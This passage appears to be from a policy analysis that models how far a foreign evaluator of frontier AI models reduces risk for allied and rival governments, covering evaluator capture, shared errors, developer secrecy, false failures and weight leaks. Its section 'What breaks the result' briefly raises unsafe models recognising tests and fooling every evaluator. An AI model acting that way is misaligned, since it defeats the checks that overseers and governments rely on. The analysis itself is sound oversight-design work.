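A foreign reviewer helps the rival almost as much as a foreign tester does, if it can catch half of the bad passes. It does little for the ally, who mostly trusts the home evaluator's honesty and worries about what it missed. Strict rules on money would help the rival as much as a foreign tester only if they lowered its estimate of capture to about 14%. Such rules might not change the estimate of a Chinese official who suspects the American government rather than the company.

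### What breaks the result

Two evaluators make the same mistakes if they use the same tests or if a model can recognise any test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may notice evaluations more often than the company believes. In the example, the foreign evaluator loses only a modest part of its benefit if one unsafe model in ten fools every evaluator. If it misses everything that an honest home evaluator misses, it helps only when the home evaluator is captured, and the ally's risk falls only from 5.7% to 5.1%. AISI and CAISI have shared software and published results together, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

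Shared loyalties between evaluators reduce the value of a test more for rival countries. If China believes that Britain and the United States would distort their results together, a British test lowers the risk from China's perspective only from 13.0% to 12.1%. A French reader would gain much more from the same test. An inclusion rule meant to reassure China would need an evaluator that China did not regard as an American partner, and few such evaluators can run frontier tests today.

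The rule can also make developers more secretive. Anthropic gave METR records that it would not publish for fear of helping competitors, and it might hesitate to share them with an institute whose government supports a competing developer. If Anthropic cut METR's access to match the institute's, the ally's risk would be 6.4%, worse than with METR alone. The rival would still gain, because it cares more about honesty than about depth. A rule could avoid this by guaranteeing the foreign evaluator a minimum of access without changing the home evaluator's access.

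The assumption that safe models always pass may not hold for an evaluator from a competing country. If that evaluator failed one safe model in ten, the ally's risk after two passes would rise only from 3.1% to 3.4%, but the rule would wrongly hold back 8% of all models. A developer would need a way to appeal, perhaps to the neutral chair from a third country.

The formula also leaves out the risk of leaks. Adding a second evaluator with equally good security roughly doubles the chance of a leak. Keeping the weights on the developer's machines would limit the damage, but the foreign evaluator may then miss more of the model's problems.
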